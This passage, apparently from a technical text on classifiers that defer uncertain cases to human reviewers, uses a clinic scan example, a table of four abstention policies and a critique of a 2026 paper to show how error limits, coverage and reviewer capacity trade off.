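Suppose the clinic accepts its 2,000 clear scans (local error 1%) and 3,000 middling ones (4%), and sends the 5,000 murky ones (20%) to specialists. It makes 140 mistakes a month, a raw error of 1.4% and a conditional error of 2.8%. Then the mix changes to 1,000 clear, 2,000 middling and 7,000 murky scans. The table shows how four policies perform on the new mix, all of which gave the clinic's original results on the old one.

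| What the clinic holds fixed | Accepted | Sent to specialists | Mistakes | Raw error | Conditional error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 490 | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Threshold, t = 10% | 3,000 | 7,000 | 90 | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Raw error, 1.4% | 3,250 | 6,750 | 140 | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Conditional error, 2.8% | 2,500 | 7,500 | 70 | 2.8% × 25% = 0.7% | 2.8% |

Fixing the coverage keeps the specialists' workload the same but multiplies the mistakes by three and a half. The clinic is also least likely to notice the extra mistakes under this policy, because the number of rejections stays the same and the clinic receives correct labels only for rejected scans. The other policies send at least 1,750 more scans to specialists each month, and if the specialists have no spare time, the queue keeps growing.

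A strict conditional limit can even stop the service. If a fault in the scanner added three percentage points to every local error, even the clearest scans would have an error of 4%. The clinic would then have to reject every scan under a conditional limit of 2.8%, but could still accept some under a raw limit.

These figures assume that the confidence score still tracks the local error. If the classifier becomes less accurate without becoming less confident, errors rise under a fixed threshold too, and the queue doesn't get longer to show it.

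Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, prove a theorem about this conflict. Their model switches at random between periods when the classifier is reliable and periods when the same score carries a higher risk. They limit the expected loss from automatic mistakes over all arriving cases, which corresponds to a limit on raw error, and work out the smallest share of cases that people must review in each period. If the average required workload exceeds the reviewers' capacity, either the queue grows without bound or the system breaks the error limit, whatever threshold is chosen. The operator has to add reviewers or accept fewer cases into the system.

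When capacity is sufficient, Wang and Rachev recommend raising the threshold as the backlog grows and lowering it while the classifier is unreliable. Their simulation only weakly supports the claim that this beats a fixed threshold. They report costs of 58.4 for the fixed threshold and 26.1 for the adaptive policy, but the fixed threshold left an average of only 0.22 cases with the reviewers, which implies that it sent them fewer than 3% of cases and kept them almost idle. The stated parameters imply that a fixed threshold that sent them half the cases would cost about 22 per minute, apparently less than either.

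### Setting both limits

A designer can set both a maximum error and a minimum coverage, as the bank did with its cheque reader. The first step is to find the highest coverage that meets the error limit. On CIFAR-10, one-sided prediction reached 80.6% coverage at a raw error target of 2%. If the minimum coverage is 75%, the operator can choose any coverage from 75% to 80.6%, depending on the price of a review. A minimum of 95% is incompatible with the error target, because meeting that target requires 1,940 reviews per 10,000 images and the minimum allows only 500.

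The joint certificates described earlier return "infeasible" in such a case, but inputs keep arriving, so the operator should decide in advance which limit to relax. Where a wrong label can do serious harm, it makes sense to keep the error limit and let cases wait, handling the most urgent first. For sorting holiday photographs, it is more sensible to keep the coverage.

A clinic could also combine the two. It might normally reject scans with a local error above 5%, where a specialist's reading becomes worth its cost, and raise that threshold to at most 10% when the backlog is long. Scans above 10% would always wait for a specialist, and if the queue kept growing, the clinic would have to hire more specialists or send patients elsewhere.
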